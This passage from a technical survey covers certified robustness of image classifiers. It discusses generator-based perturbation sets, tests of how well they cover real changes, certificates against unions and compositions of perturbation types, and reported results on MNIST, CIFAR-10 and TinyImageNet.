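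*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) proves an upper limit on a GAN's precision, the share of generated images that could have come from the real data. According to Salmona and colleagues, it proposes rejecting images generated from latent codes where the generator's output changes very quickly. This would leave holes in a certificate's latent ball, and a verifier would have to describe the resulting set.

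Khayatkhoei and colleagues instead use several generators, one for each group. They found that with too few generators, some still produce samples in the gaps between groups, while too many, chosen equally often, leave parts of the data uncovered. A verifier would have to check every generator's latent ball, but it could ignore how often each generator is chosen.

Despite these limits, a generator can in principle cover a single connected group well. *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (2019) proves that, for any two data surfaces of the same dimension, some network maps the first almost onto the second. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

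### Two properties of a learned set

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have for a real pair (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. The set has the necessary subset property with error δ if it contains an image within δ of x̃. It has the sufficient likelihood property if the model assigns x̃ at least a stated likelihood, averaged over random codes from the latent ball. Because the model treats differences from the decoded image as Gaussian noise, this roughly means that the images decoded from these codes should not be too far from x̃ on average.

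The necessary subset property guards against a perturbation set that is too small, while the sufficient likelihood property discourages one that is too large, but only on average.

Their main theorem links the necessary subset property to the training loss of the conditional autoencoder. It makes two assumptions about the pair:

- Random codes from the encoder's Gaussian decode to images whose average squared distance from x̃ is at most D.
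- Coordinate i adds at most Kᵢ/2 to the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior network's Gaussian.

Let r be the radius of a ball that contains a share p of a standard Gaussian with k coordinates. The theorem guarantees that the learned set of radius

ε = B · r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

contains an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most D/p. The factor B, which follows from the Kᵢ, limits how much larger the encoder's standard deviation can be than the prior's in any coordinate.

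The proof finds a suitable code and then bounds its length:

1. A share p of the encoder's codes lie within r standard deviations of the encoder's mean. If all of them had a squared error above D/p, they alone would push the average above D. At least one must therefore have an error of D/p or less.
2. Measured in the prior's standard deviations, this code is at most B · r from the encoder's mean.
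3. The encoder's mean is at most √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) from the prior's mean, because a larger distance would violate the limit on the KL divergence. Adding the two distances gives ε.

With perfect training, D and every Kᵢ would be zero, so the set of radius r would contain x̃ exactly. Wong and Kolter note that autoencoders usually fall some way short of this ideal. A second theorem bounds the average error of random images from the set, but its bound is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the Kᵢ.

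### What the measured errors mean in pixels

Wong and Kolter report approximation errors of 0.11 for rotated, rescaled and shifted MNIST digits, 0.005 for CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting changes. The ℓ2 distances these errors imply depend on whether they are squared distances per image or per pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, an error of 0.005 would be a distance of 0.07 if it covers the whole image, but 3.9 if it applies to each of the 3,072 values.

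In their appendix, the researchers write that they average the reconstruction error over all pixels to match the other metrics, although their formulas there omit the division by the number of pixels. Example code from their research group, Locus Lab (2020), also averages over pixel values.

The reported errors also make sense only as averages per pixel value. The average error between a real CIFAR-10 corruption and a random image from the learned set is 0.029. If that were the squared error summed over a whole image, the distance between the two images would be 0.17, far too small for a difference like that between severe fog and severe blur.

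The MNIST errors use another scale. In a separate test, Wong and Kolter trained generators to imitate noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, and the approximation errors were 0.25 and 0.27. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the unaltered digit would approximate the noisy one better than the generators did, with an error of at most 0.3² = 0.09. The reported errors are consistent with the program dividing pixel values by their standard deviation in MNIST, about 0.308. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 would then have an average squared size of 0.32, slightly above both reported errors.

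On that scale, the generators were hardly better at reproducing the noise than the unaltered digit was. One of them had a 784-number code for a 784-pixel digit, which is long enough in principle to remove the volume limit, but a long code does not ensure good coverage.

The next table converts the errors into ℓ2 distances, assuming that CIFAR-10 and lighting values run from 0 to 1.

| Learned change | Values per image | Reported error | ℓ2 distance |
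|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation, scale and shift | 1,764 | 0.11 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 3,072 | 0.005 | 3.9 |
| Lighting | 70,125 | 0.006 | 20.5 |

These distances come from averages over many pairs, so some images are further from the set. When the lighting images are four times as wide and tall, the error per value rises only to 0.009, but the ℓ2 distance grows to about 100.

The errors are also upper bounds, because a better search might find a closer image. It probably would for CIFAR-10, where the figure of 0.005 comes from decoding the encoder's mean code. Random codes from the encoder's Gaussian give an average error of only 0.00057, or a distance of 1.3, presumably because the decoder was trained on such noisy codes.

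These random codes are much longer than the mean codes. If the encoder's standard deviations are no larger than the prior's, the reported KL divergence of 69.3 implies a typical length of at most about 25, which is still within the learned set's radius of 28.

The theorem gives a weaker result. For a pair with the average KL divergence and p = 1/2, r is 22.4 and the second term of ε is 11.8. Since B is at least 1, the theorem applies only at a radius of at least 34, where it guarantees an image within 1.9 of x̃. A smaller p would reduce the radius, but a radius of 28 would require a p so small that the error bound D/p becomes useless. Only the measurements, therefore, are evidence that the set of radius 28 covers real corruptions.

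### Adding a norm ball around every generated image

A norm-ball certificate can extend the guarantee from generated images to nearby real ones. Suppose the classifier gives the same label to every image within ℓ2 distance ρ of g(z, x) for some code z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. Then a real changed image x̃ also gets that label if it is within ρ of any of these generated images. The certified set is now a tube around the generated images instead of a surface with no volume.

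If ρ is large enough, the tube also covers rounding error. Rounding a generated CIFAR-10 image to steps of 1/255 for storage moves it by at most 0.11.

A verifier can attempt such a proof by adding a change δ to the generated image before it enters the classifier, and limiting both z and δ. This gives up the main advantage of short codes, because with eight code numbers and 784 pixels, the number of free inputs rises from 8 to 792.

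A Lipschitz bound avoids this, and the verifier still searches over only eight numbers. If the verifier proves that the classifier's margin never falls below M on the generated images, and the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, then every generated image has a certified radius of M/(√2 · L).

The harder problem is the size of ρ, which must be about 3.9 for the CIFAR-10 set when starting from the encoder's mean codes. A ball of that radius lets an adversary change every pixel value by 18 steps out of 255. Smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies a radius of at most 3.8σ, so certifying 3.9 would require noise with a standard deviation larger than the whole range of pixel values. Even at radius 1, the Gaussian classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues reached only an estimated 40.5% on CIFAR-10.

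The encoder's random codes would reduce ρ to 1.3, much closer to what is possible, but they need a latent radius of about 25. Wong and Kolter's smoothing certified no images at a latent radius of 10.2. With this generator, a combined certificate therefore cannot have both a small pixel radius and a small latent radius. Reducing ρ to 0.5 would require an error per pixel value of 0.00008, which is 1/60 of the error for the mean codes and 1/7 of the error for the random codes.

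Better training may not reduce the generator's error enough. Locus Lab's example trains a generator only on corrupted versions of one frog photograph. The generator's closest images still have an average error of about 0.0017, or a distance of 2.3, though the training run was short.

The combined certificate also connects two kinds of adversarial example: on-manifold examples, which lie on the surface formed by natural or generated images, and off-manifold examples, which do not. A latent certificate rules out only examples on the generator's surface. A norm-ball certificate rules out both kinds, but only close to the original image, which is why the digits generated by Song and colleagues could fool a certified classifier.

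Zhang and colleagues caution that their latent results do not replace tests against pixel changes. The tube covers off-manifold changes only up to a distance ρ from each generated image.

### Images whose true label has changed

A learned set can also contain images for which the original label is no longer correct. A one may slant until it looks like a seven, or a shadow may hide the object completely. If a verifier certifies a constant label on such a set, the classifier must be wrong about at least one image in it, so a classifier that labels every image correctly could not get the certificate.

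The sufficient likelihood property limits only the average error over codes, so it does not exclude these images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that depends on one code number and is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 10 high and reaches 0.01 to either side of zero, the average error over random codes is about 0.04, but an adversary can choose the code at the peak, where the error is 10.

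They therefore also searched each set for the image furthest from the real changed image. On CIFAR-10, they found an error of 0.17 per value, a distance of about 23. This number does not measure label changes either. As they point out, a set of rotated digits always contains images that are far apart in pixels, although they all show the same digit.

Wu and colleagues verified generators with sigmoid outputs. They acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that counterexamples can expose a faulty generator as well as a faulty classifier.

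Examining counterexamples exposes only some of the generator's faults. If the classifier gives a garbled image the expected label, the proof succeeds and no counterexample appears. Counterexamples also can't reveal real changes that the generator never produces, because the verifier searches only the generator's images. Finding these missing changes requires real data. Even when a proof succeeds, people need to look at samples from the set to find images whose correct label has changed.

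### Testing coverage on held-out changes

A coverage test needs real pairs that weren't used to train the generator or choose ε and ρ. For each pair, a program searches the latent ball for a code whose image is within ρ of x̃. If it finds one, the pair is covered. Otherwise, the pair may be uncovered, or the search may have missed a code that exists.

Wong and Kolter chose the radius ε from validation data, but new perturbations can still exceed it. The table compares ε with the longest mean code in the test data for three CIFAR-10 models, each trained on different pairs.

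| Pairs used in training | Radius from validation data | Longest test code |
|---|---|---|
| Original with corrupted | 28 | 26.6 |
| Any two versions, including the original | 34 | 31.3 |
| Two corrupted versions | 28 | 29.6 |

In the third model, at least one test code was outside the ball. The program could still decode a shortened version of that code, but the result might be further from the real image.

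The number of independent examples limits how much coverage a test can establish. If all n examples are covered, the true coverage is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For n = 1,000, this bound is 99.7%. The lighting dataset has only 30 test scenes, so even if all of them were covered, the bound would be just 90.5% of scenes. Testing each scene under 25 lighting conditions adds little if the failures tend to occur in the same scenes.

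Coverage and certified accuracy together guarantee a minimum accuracy under real changes. Suppose 80% of test images are correctly classified and have a combined certificate, and 99% of real changes fall inside the tube. In the worst case, the 1% of changes outside the tube all affect certified images, so at least 79% of the changed images still get the right label.

This guarantee holds only for changes from the same source as the test data. A generator that covers the fog in one dataset may miss the fog that another camera records. Coverage could also be 99% overall but much lower for a small group of images, such as the faces that Asim and colleagues' generators reconstructed badly.

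### Invertible flows and diffusion models

A normalizing flow is an invertible generator, so every image has exactly one code. Asim and colleagues point out that flows therefore have zero representation error. The code must contain as many numbers as the image, which is 12,288 for their 64-by-64 color images.

Even if a generator can produce every image, a certificate covers only the images whose codes lie in a ball of limited radius ε. For example, the generator g(z) = (z₁, 0.01 · z₂) can produce every two-pixel image, but codes of length up to 2 only let the second pixel vary between −0.02 and 0.02. A value of 0.5 would need a code of length at least 50. If ε is large enough to include every real change, the set may also include many images with different labels.

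Flows have the same difficulty with separate modes. According to Salmona and colleagues, earlier work showed that a flow cannot split a connected set of codes into separate groups of images. As a flow approximates such groups more closely, its inverse has to stretch some distances by a factor that grows without limit.

Smoothing over a flow's latent codes gives a certificate that applies to changed images, unlike the one for Wong and Kolter's generator. Let a change δ turn image x into g(g⁻¹(x) + δ), where g is the flow. Applying δ₁ and then δ₂ gives the same image as applying δ₁ + δ₂ once, so the change is additive. A deployed classifier can compute the code of any image it receives, add noise to that code and take a vote over its predictions.

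Rounding weakens this result. If the inverse stretches distances by a factor of up to 100, rounding a CIFAR-10 image to storable pixel values can move its code by up to 11. The certified latent radius would have to exceed 11 to leave room for any deliberate change.

Deterministic verification becomes harder because a verifier cannot split the ranges of 12,288 code numbers as it can with short codes. Glow, the flow that Asim and colleagues use, also multiplies one half of its data by factors computed from the other half. These products are not piecewise linear, so exact ReLU solvers cannot handle them directly.

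Diffusion models can also reach the entire image space, as *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) notes, though they usually require more computation. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models fitted separate modes well in experiments while the Lipschitz constant of the trained network stayed fairly small. But the model applies this network many times, so the stretching can multiply. If each of 50 steps stretches distances by up to 10%, the whole process can stretch them by up to a factor of about 117.

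The same growth affects a verifier, because it propagates bounds through a copy of the network at every step. The usual process also adds fresh noise at each step, and all of it is part of the code. Salmona and colleagues count d(N + 1) code numbers for an image with d values and a process with N steps. For a CIFAR-10 image and 50 steps, that is 156,672 free inputs. Fixing all but the starting noise would reduce the number to 3,072, but the certificate would then cover only the images that the fixed noise can produce.

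## Certificates against unions of perturbation types

A generator trained on fog does not cover rotations, and a small norm ball covers neither. One way to widen a threat model is to let the adversary choose among several perturbation types for each input. The perturbation set is then the union

S(x) = S₁(x) ∪ … ∪ Sₙ(x).

Union accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which a classifier gives the correct label everywhere in S(x). Certified union accuracy is the share for which this is proven.

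A classifier is certified at an input for a union of perturbation sets exactly when it is certified there for each set. Proofs for the individual sets together cover every image in the union, and a proof for the union covers each set. A verifier can therefore handle the perturbation types one at a time.

Certificates for individual perturbation types combine into a certificate for their union only if they all apply to the same classifier. Smoothing the same network with Gaussian pixel noise and with brightness flows produces two different classifiers, so their certificates cannot be combined this way. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither.

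### How far union accuracy can fall

Suppose a verifier certifies 70 of 100 test images against ℓ1 changes, 60 against ℓ2 changes and 65 against ℓ∞ changes. Union accuracy, the share of images certified against all three, is 60% if every image that fails for ℓ1 or ℓ∞ also fails for ℓ2. It could also be zero, because the 30 + 40 + 35 = 105 failures are enough for every image to fail at least once. In general, union accuracy is at most the smallest individual accuracy and at least 100% minus the sum of the failure rates (or zero, if that is negative).

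A trained network's accuracy against a union of perturbation types tends to be close to its accuracy against the hardest type alone, which is the highest it can be. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks classified most images correctly under either every type they tested or none.

A certificate for one ball covers a whole union if that ball contains the others. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains the ℓ1 ball of radius R and, for images with d values, the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore also covers ℓ1 changes of up to 0.5 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255. Unions are harder to certify when each ball extends well beyond the others.

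### A trade-off between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness

Tramèr and Boneh describe a two-class problem in which no classifier can beat guessing on a union. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of features:

- x₀ equals y with a high probability, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone. But the features' sum has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

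A classifier that uses only x₀ is robust to every ℓ∞ change below 1, but an ℓ1 change of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the sum is robust to that ℓ1 change, which moves the sum by at most 2, but not to an ℓ∞ change of 0.06, which can move it by 600.

Using both kinds of features does not help. Let the ℓ∞ adversary shift every weak feature by 2η against the label, and let the ℓ1 adversary reverse the sign of x₀. The proof compares their results:

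1. The ℓ∞ change to an input labeled +1 leaves x₀ as it was and makes the weak features look like those of class −1.
2. The ℓ1 change to an input labeled −1 makes x₀ look like that of class +1 and leaves the weak features as they were.
3. The two results have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often on both. That answer is right for the input labeled +1 and wrong for the input labeled −1.
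4. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the accuracies under the two changes add up to exactly 100%.

Union accuracy cannot exceed the smaller of these two accuracies, so it is at most 50%, which a constant classifier achieves. Neither better training nor a tighter verifier can overcome this limit. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

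They caution that real data are much more complicated. On CIFAR-10, they found a milder trade-off. Separately trained networks were 71.0% accurate against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 66.2% accurate against ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. Without a trade-off, one network could have reached 66.2% on the union, but the best single network reached 61.1%.

### Training against several types

Tramèr and Boneh tried two kinds of adversarial training for unions of perturbation types. They attacked each image with every type in the union, then trained on either the most damaging result (worst-case training) or all the results (average training).

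Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that attacks run separately cannot exploit the larger set. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the types at every step of one attack:

1. From the current image, take one step suited to each norm. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, while the ℓ1 step changes only a few pixels.
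2. Project each result onto the ball for its own norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can start in the ℓ∞ ball and finish in the ℓ1 ball. On MNIST, with radii of 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞, training with this search reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training.

It also did best on CIFAR-10, but a later test in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) found no advantage over worst-case training. The table gives union accuracy under attack for radii of 12, 0.5 and about 8/255. It also includes a method from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) that needs less compute because it trains on one randomly chosen perturbation type per batch. The times are for fine-tuning the same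 small network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein, 2022 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 34.9% | 44.0% | 466 |
| Average | 40.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Multi steepest descent | 47.0% | 43.9% | 306 |
| One random type per batch | – | 40.4% | 161 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only | – | 42.4% | 160 |

Maini and colleagues had found worst-case training very sensitive to its settings, which may explain why its result improved so much. Croce and Hein used the method in the last row to fine-tune a much larger network for three epochs and reached 51.2%.

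Attacks can give especially misleading estimates of robustness to unions of perturbation types. One MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only against ℓ∞ changes kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack, but 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Its first layer ignores pixel values below 0.3. An ℓ2 attack can push a few black pixels past that threshold, but the gradient for those pixels is zero below it, so it gives no information about which pixels to change.

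### The convex hull of two balls

The method in the table's last row leaves out ℓ2 attacks because of a theorem in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019). The theorem concerns affine classifiers, whose class scores are weighted sums of the pixels plus a constant. The inputs that such a classifier assigns to one class form a convex set. If that set contains an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball around x, it also contains their convex hull, which includes every point on a line segment joining the two balls.

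In two dimensions, let the ℓ∞ ball have radius 1 and the ℓ1 ball radius 1.5. The ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose tips extend 0.5 beyond the square's sides. The largest circle inside their union has radius 1.12, because the union has notches at points such as (1, 0.5). The convex hull fills these notches, so the largest circle inside it has radius 1.34.

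For radii ε₁ and ε∞ with ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞, so that neither ball contains the other, the largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

r_p = ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The corresponding radius for the union alone is

(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

The formula for the hull comes from finding how close a flat boundary can get to x without cutting into either ball. The boundary is the set of changes δ with ⟨v, δ⟩ = 1. It stays out of the ℓ1 ball if no entry of v exceeds 1/ε₁ in size, and out of the ℓ∞ ball if the sizes of the entries add up to at most 1/ε∞. Its ℓp distance from x is 1/‖v‖_q, so the closest boundary has the largest ‖v‖_q. This norm is largest when the sum of the entries' sizes is concentrated in as few entries as the limit on each entry allows.

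For CIFAR-10 with ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, each entry can be at most 1/12 and their total at most 31.875. That allows 382 entries of 1/12 and one of half that size. Hence ‖v‖₂ = √382.25 / 12, and the ℓ2 radius is

12 / √382.25 = 0.6138.

The 2022 paper gives 0.6178 for the same formula and radii, apparently a misprint. This does not affect its argument, because both values exceed the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the union alone has radius 0.218, so without the hull, robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes would not imply ℓ2 robustness at radius 0.5.

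The theorem fails when a neural network's decision boundary bends, as it can. In the two-dimensional example, the point (1.2, 0.5), at ℓ2 distance 1.3 from the origin, lies in the convex hull but in neither ball. A network could classify every point in both balls correctly and still misclassify this one.

A ReLU network is affine within each region where no unit switches on or off. In the theorem, the flat boundaries of the region containing x and the flat surfaces where two classes tie can replace the classifier's boundary. If all of them are at least ρ₁ from x in ℓ1 distance and ρ∞ in ℓ∞ distance, putting these two numbers into the formula gives a valid ℓp certificate. These regions are usually tiny in an ordinary network.

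Outside these regions the formula is only a rule of thumb, though Croce and Hein found experimental support for it in 2022. They fine-tuned networks with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii, all of which gave a hull radius of about 0.62. The networks were about equally robust to ℓ2 attacks, even though the radius for the union alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44.

### Certified training with larger linear regions

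MMR-Universal, the training method in the 2019 paper, penalizes decision boundaries and the boundaries of the network's affine regions when they are too close to a training image in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance. This enlarges the affine regions, so fewer ReLUs switch within each ball and ordinary verifiers compute tighter bounds. Croce and Hein then certified the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls separately with existing verifiers.

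The table gives errors instead of accuracies. The certified error is the share of test images that lack a certificate for at least one ball, including all misclassified images. The last column gives the lowest certified error among ten other training methods.

| Test set | Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Error, unaltered | Error under attack | Certified error | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
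| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 18.6% | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 16.0% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

The certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.4%, with the tradeoff that the model misclassified almost half of the unaltered images. The bounds are nearly tight on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, where attacks produced errors on almost every uncertified image.

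The high certified errors of the other methods do not always mean that their networks are fragile. One MNIST network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness had a certified ℓ∞ error of 4.4%, and attacks on the whole union found errors on only 4.8% of images. But training had made the network easy to verify only for ℓ∞, so the verifier could not certify any image against ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes, and the certified union error was 100%.

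### Combining uniform and Gaussian smoothing

In randomized smoothing, Gaussian noise is best for ℓ2 changes and uniform noise for ℓ1 changes. If every pixel receives uniform noise between −λ and λ, and the winning class has probability p_A, the certified ℓ1 radius is

R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, run both kinds of smoothing on the same base network and combine the answers:

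| Uniform and Gaussian votes | Combined answer | Certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | That label | The larger radius in each norm |
| One abstains | The other's label | The other's radii |
| Different labels | Abstain | 0 |
| Both abstain | Abstain | 0 |

Suppose both votes give class A a probability of 0.9. Uniform smoothing with λ = 1 certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.8. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, which also covers ℓ1 changes up to 0.64. The combined classifier then reports 0.8 for ℓ1 and 0.64 for ℓ2.

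These radii guarantee less than an ordinary certificate does, because the combined classifier may abstain within them. If an adversary changes one pixel by 0.7, the uniform vote must still favor A, but the Gaussian vote may switch to B, in which case the combined classifier abstains. Its answer is certain to stay A only while both certificates hold, which here means for changes of up to 0.64.

The rule for abstentions can produce a wrong label. Close to the edge of its radius, the uniform vote may favor A too narrowly for a finite sample to confirm. If it abstains while the Gaussian vote confidently gives B, the combined answer is B. Abstaining whenever either vote abstains would prevent this but leave more images without an answer.

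Nandi and colleagues report average certified radii on CIFAR-10, counting misclassified images as zero. At about 60% accuracy on unaltered images, their averages were 0.783 for ℓ1 and 0.742 for ℓ2. The best earlier training method, with Gaussian smoothing alone, averaged 0.734 for both. Their main results do not include union accuracy, which cannot be calculated from these averages. The gain for unions is modest because an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.783 extends only slightly beyond an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.742.

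### Deterministic training for several norms

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) presents CURE, a set of methods for training networks to have deterministic certificates against unions of perturbation types. Intervals that cover a whole ball give loose bounds, so for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, CURE first finds an adversarial example in a slightly smaller ball and then propagates only a small box around it. This box misses most of the ball, so the training bound doesn't certify robustness over the whole ball, and a separate verifier computes the certificates after training.

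Three versions combine the two losses as in adversarial training: "Joint" adds them, "Max" takes the larger, and "Random" uses each norm for half of every batch. Jiang and colleagues then add two techniques to improve union accuracy:

- Bound alignment looks at training images that the network already certifies for one norm. It penalizes differences between the bounds on the class margins for ℓ2 and for ℓ∞.
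- Gradient projection also computes an ordinary training update. For each layer, it mixes in the part of that update that points in the same direction as the certified one.

The reason for bound alignment is that

union error = error for the harder norm + share of images that fail only for the easier norm.

"Scratch" uses both techniques from the start. "Fine-tune" applies bound alignment to a network already trained for ℓ∞. The table gives certified union accuracy, with radii in the order ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞.

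| Training | MNIST (2, 1, 0.3) | CIFAR-10 (1, 0.5, 8/255) | TinyImageNet (72/255, 36/255, 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 38.5% | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Joint | 50.3% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Max | 46.5% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| Random | 50.3% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Fine-tune | 63.2% | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| Scratch | 70.5% | 26.3% | 22.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% for the three datasets, but these are improvements over ℓ∞ training in percentage points, not accuracies.

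On CIFAR-10, adding bound alignment to Max raised union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. Most of this gain came from the hardest norm, ℓ2, where certified accuracy rose from 19.5% to 28.1%. Better overlap between the failures contributed less, since the gap between ℓ2 and union accuracy narrowed only from 2.7 to 1.8 points. The fine-tuned network has the highest union accuracy, but it labels only 40.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51.8% for ℓ∞ training.

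The results on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, are less certain. Almost all the certified percentages there are multiples of 1/170, which suggests the test used only 170 images. The difference between Random and Scratch would then be two images.

Training for several norms also helped against some changes it did not include, although the results for rotations do not show a benefit from combining norms. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 35.0% of images against rotations of up to 10° for the Joint network, 27.8% for the network trained only for ℓ∞, and 36.6% for the one trained only for ℓ2. Against arbitrary changes to a 2 by 2 pixel patch, the Random network reached 16.0% after training with smaller radii, while both single-norm networks had no certificates.

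### Results from 2025 and 2026

The current version of the CURE paper appears to report the best deterministic certified accuracies for unions in which no single ball nearly contains the others. These are well below the accuracy that adversarially trained networks keep under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 29.3% with an ℓ1 radius of 1, whereas Croce and Hein report 51.2% accuracy under attack with an ℓ1 radius of 12 and the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii.

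Certificates for a single norm have scaled much further than certificates for unions. In 2026, Hu and colleagues obtained deterministic ImageNet certificates for an ℓ2 radius of 1. These also cover ℓ1 changes of up to 1 and, for images with 150,528 values, ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

The same inclusion could be useful on TinyImageNet, where an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.44 contains all three balls in the CURE test. A network certified at that radius would need no special training for unions. The CIFAR-10 test would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 and the MNIST test one of 8.4, much larger than the ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1 used in those tests.

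## Certificates against perturbations applied together

A union lets an adversary rotate an image or darken it, but not both. A composition allows both. If T₁(x, a) is the image that one change makes from x with parameter a, and T₂ applies another change to the result, the perturbation set is

S(x) = {T₂(T₁(x, a), b) : a and b within their limits}.

Separate certificates for rotation and darkening do not certify a classifier against both applied together. The darkening certificate covers only darkened versions of the original image x, so it does not apply when the adversary darkens a rotated image. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" as long as the rotation in degrees plus the darkening in percent stays below 40. It withstands either a 30° rotation or a 30% darkening alone, but fails when the adversary applies both.

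When the same norm measures two perturbations, their sizes can be added. By the triangle inequality, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers any two pixel changes applied together if their ℓ2 norms sum to at most 1. Rotations usually change pixel values far too much for such a certificate to cover them.

### Shared budgets and full budgets

Tramèr and Boneh studied an adversary that splits one budget between two types of perturbation, with a share β for one and 1 − β for the other. With β = 0.5, it may use half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation.

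When an attacker splits a perturbation budget between two ℓp balls, the resulting mixtures form the convex hull of the balls, so a linear classifier that withstands both balls also withstands every mixture. This can fail for rotations, because half of a rotation can do more than half of the damage. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for certain linear classifiers in their two-class problem, splitting the budget between ℓ∞ noise and spatial changes is strictly stronger than choosing one of them. They also found a setting in which a nonlinear classifier can withstand the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, but no classifier can withstand the mixtures.

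Their experiments followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.1% against the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise to 58.0% when the two were mixed. It fell further when ℓ∞ noise was mixed with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, from 65.7% against the union to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that a shared budget restricts the adversary unreasonably, because faint noise is just as hard to see on a rotated image as on an upright one. They therefore give each perturbation its full budget.

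One analysis uses a two-class problem like that of Tramèr and Boneh, with one strong feature and many weak ones. A spatial change swaps the strong feature with a weak one. If the swap can reach an eighth of the positions and the noise is large enough to reverse the weak features, no linear classifier can do better than chance.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, so Rowe and colleagues also trained several on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy under attack, in percent. "Spatial" means rotation and shift, and "either" means the union.

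| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ noise | Spatial | Either | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Spatial | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both together | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Random choice of noise, spatial or both | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The network trained on the worse of the two changes had the best union accuracy. However, it classified at least 35% of the test images correctly under the union attack but misclassified them when the changes were combined. Training only on combined changes helped less than training on a random mixture, even against combined changes.

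The true accuracies may be even lower, because the attack chooses the rotation and shift before it adds noise. It tries 300 combinations and keeps the most damaging one, but another rotation might do less damage alone and leave the image more vulnerable to noise.

### The order of the changes

A certificate for perturbations applied in one order need not hold for another, because the order can change the resulting image. Adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.5 and then multiplying by 1.4 gives 0.98, while multiplying first gives 0.90. Similarly, a blur removes much of the noise an adversary adds before it, but none of the noise added afterwards. Six perturbations can be applied in 720 different orders.

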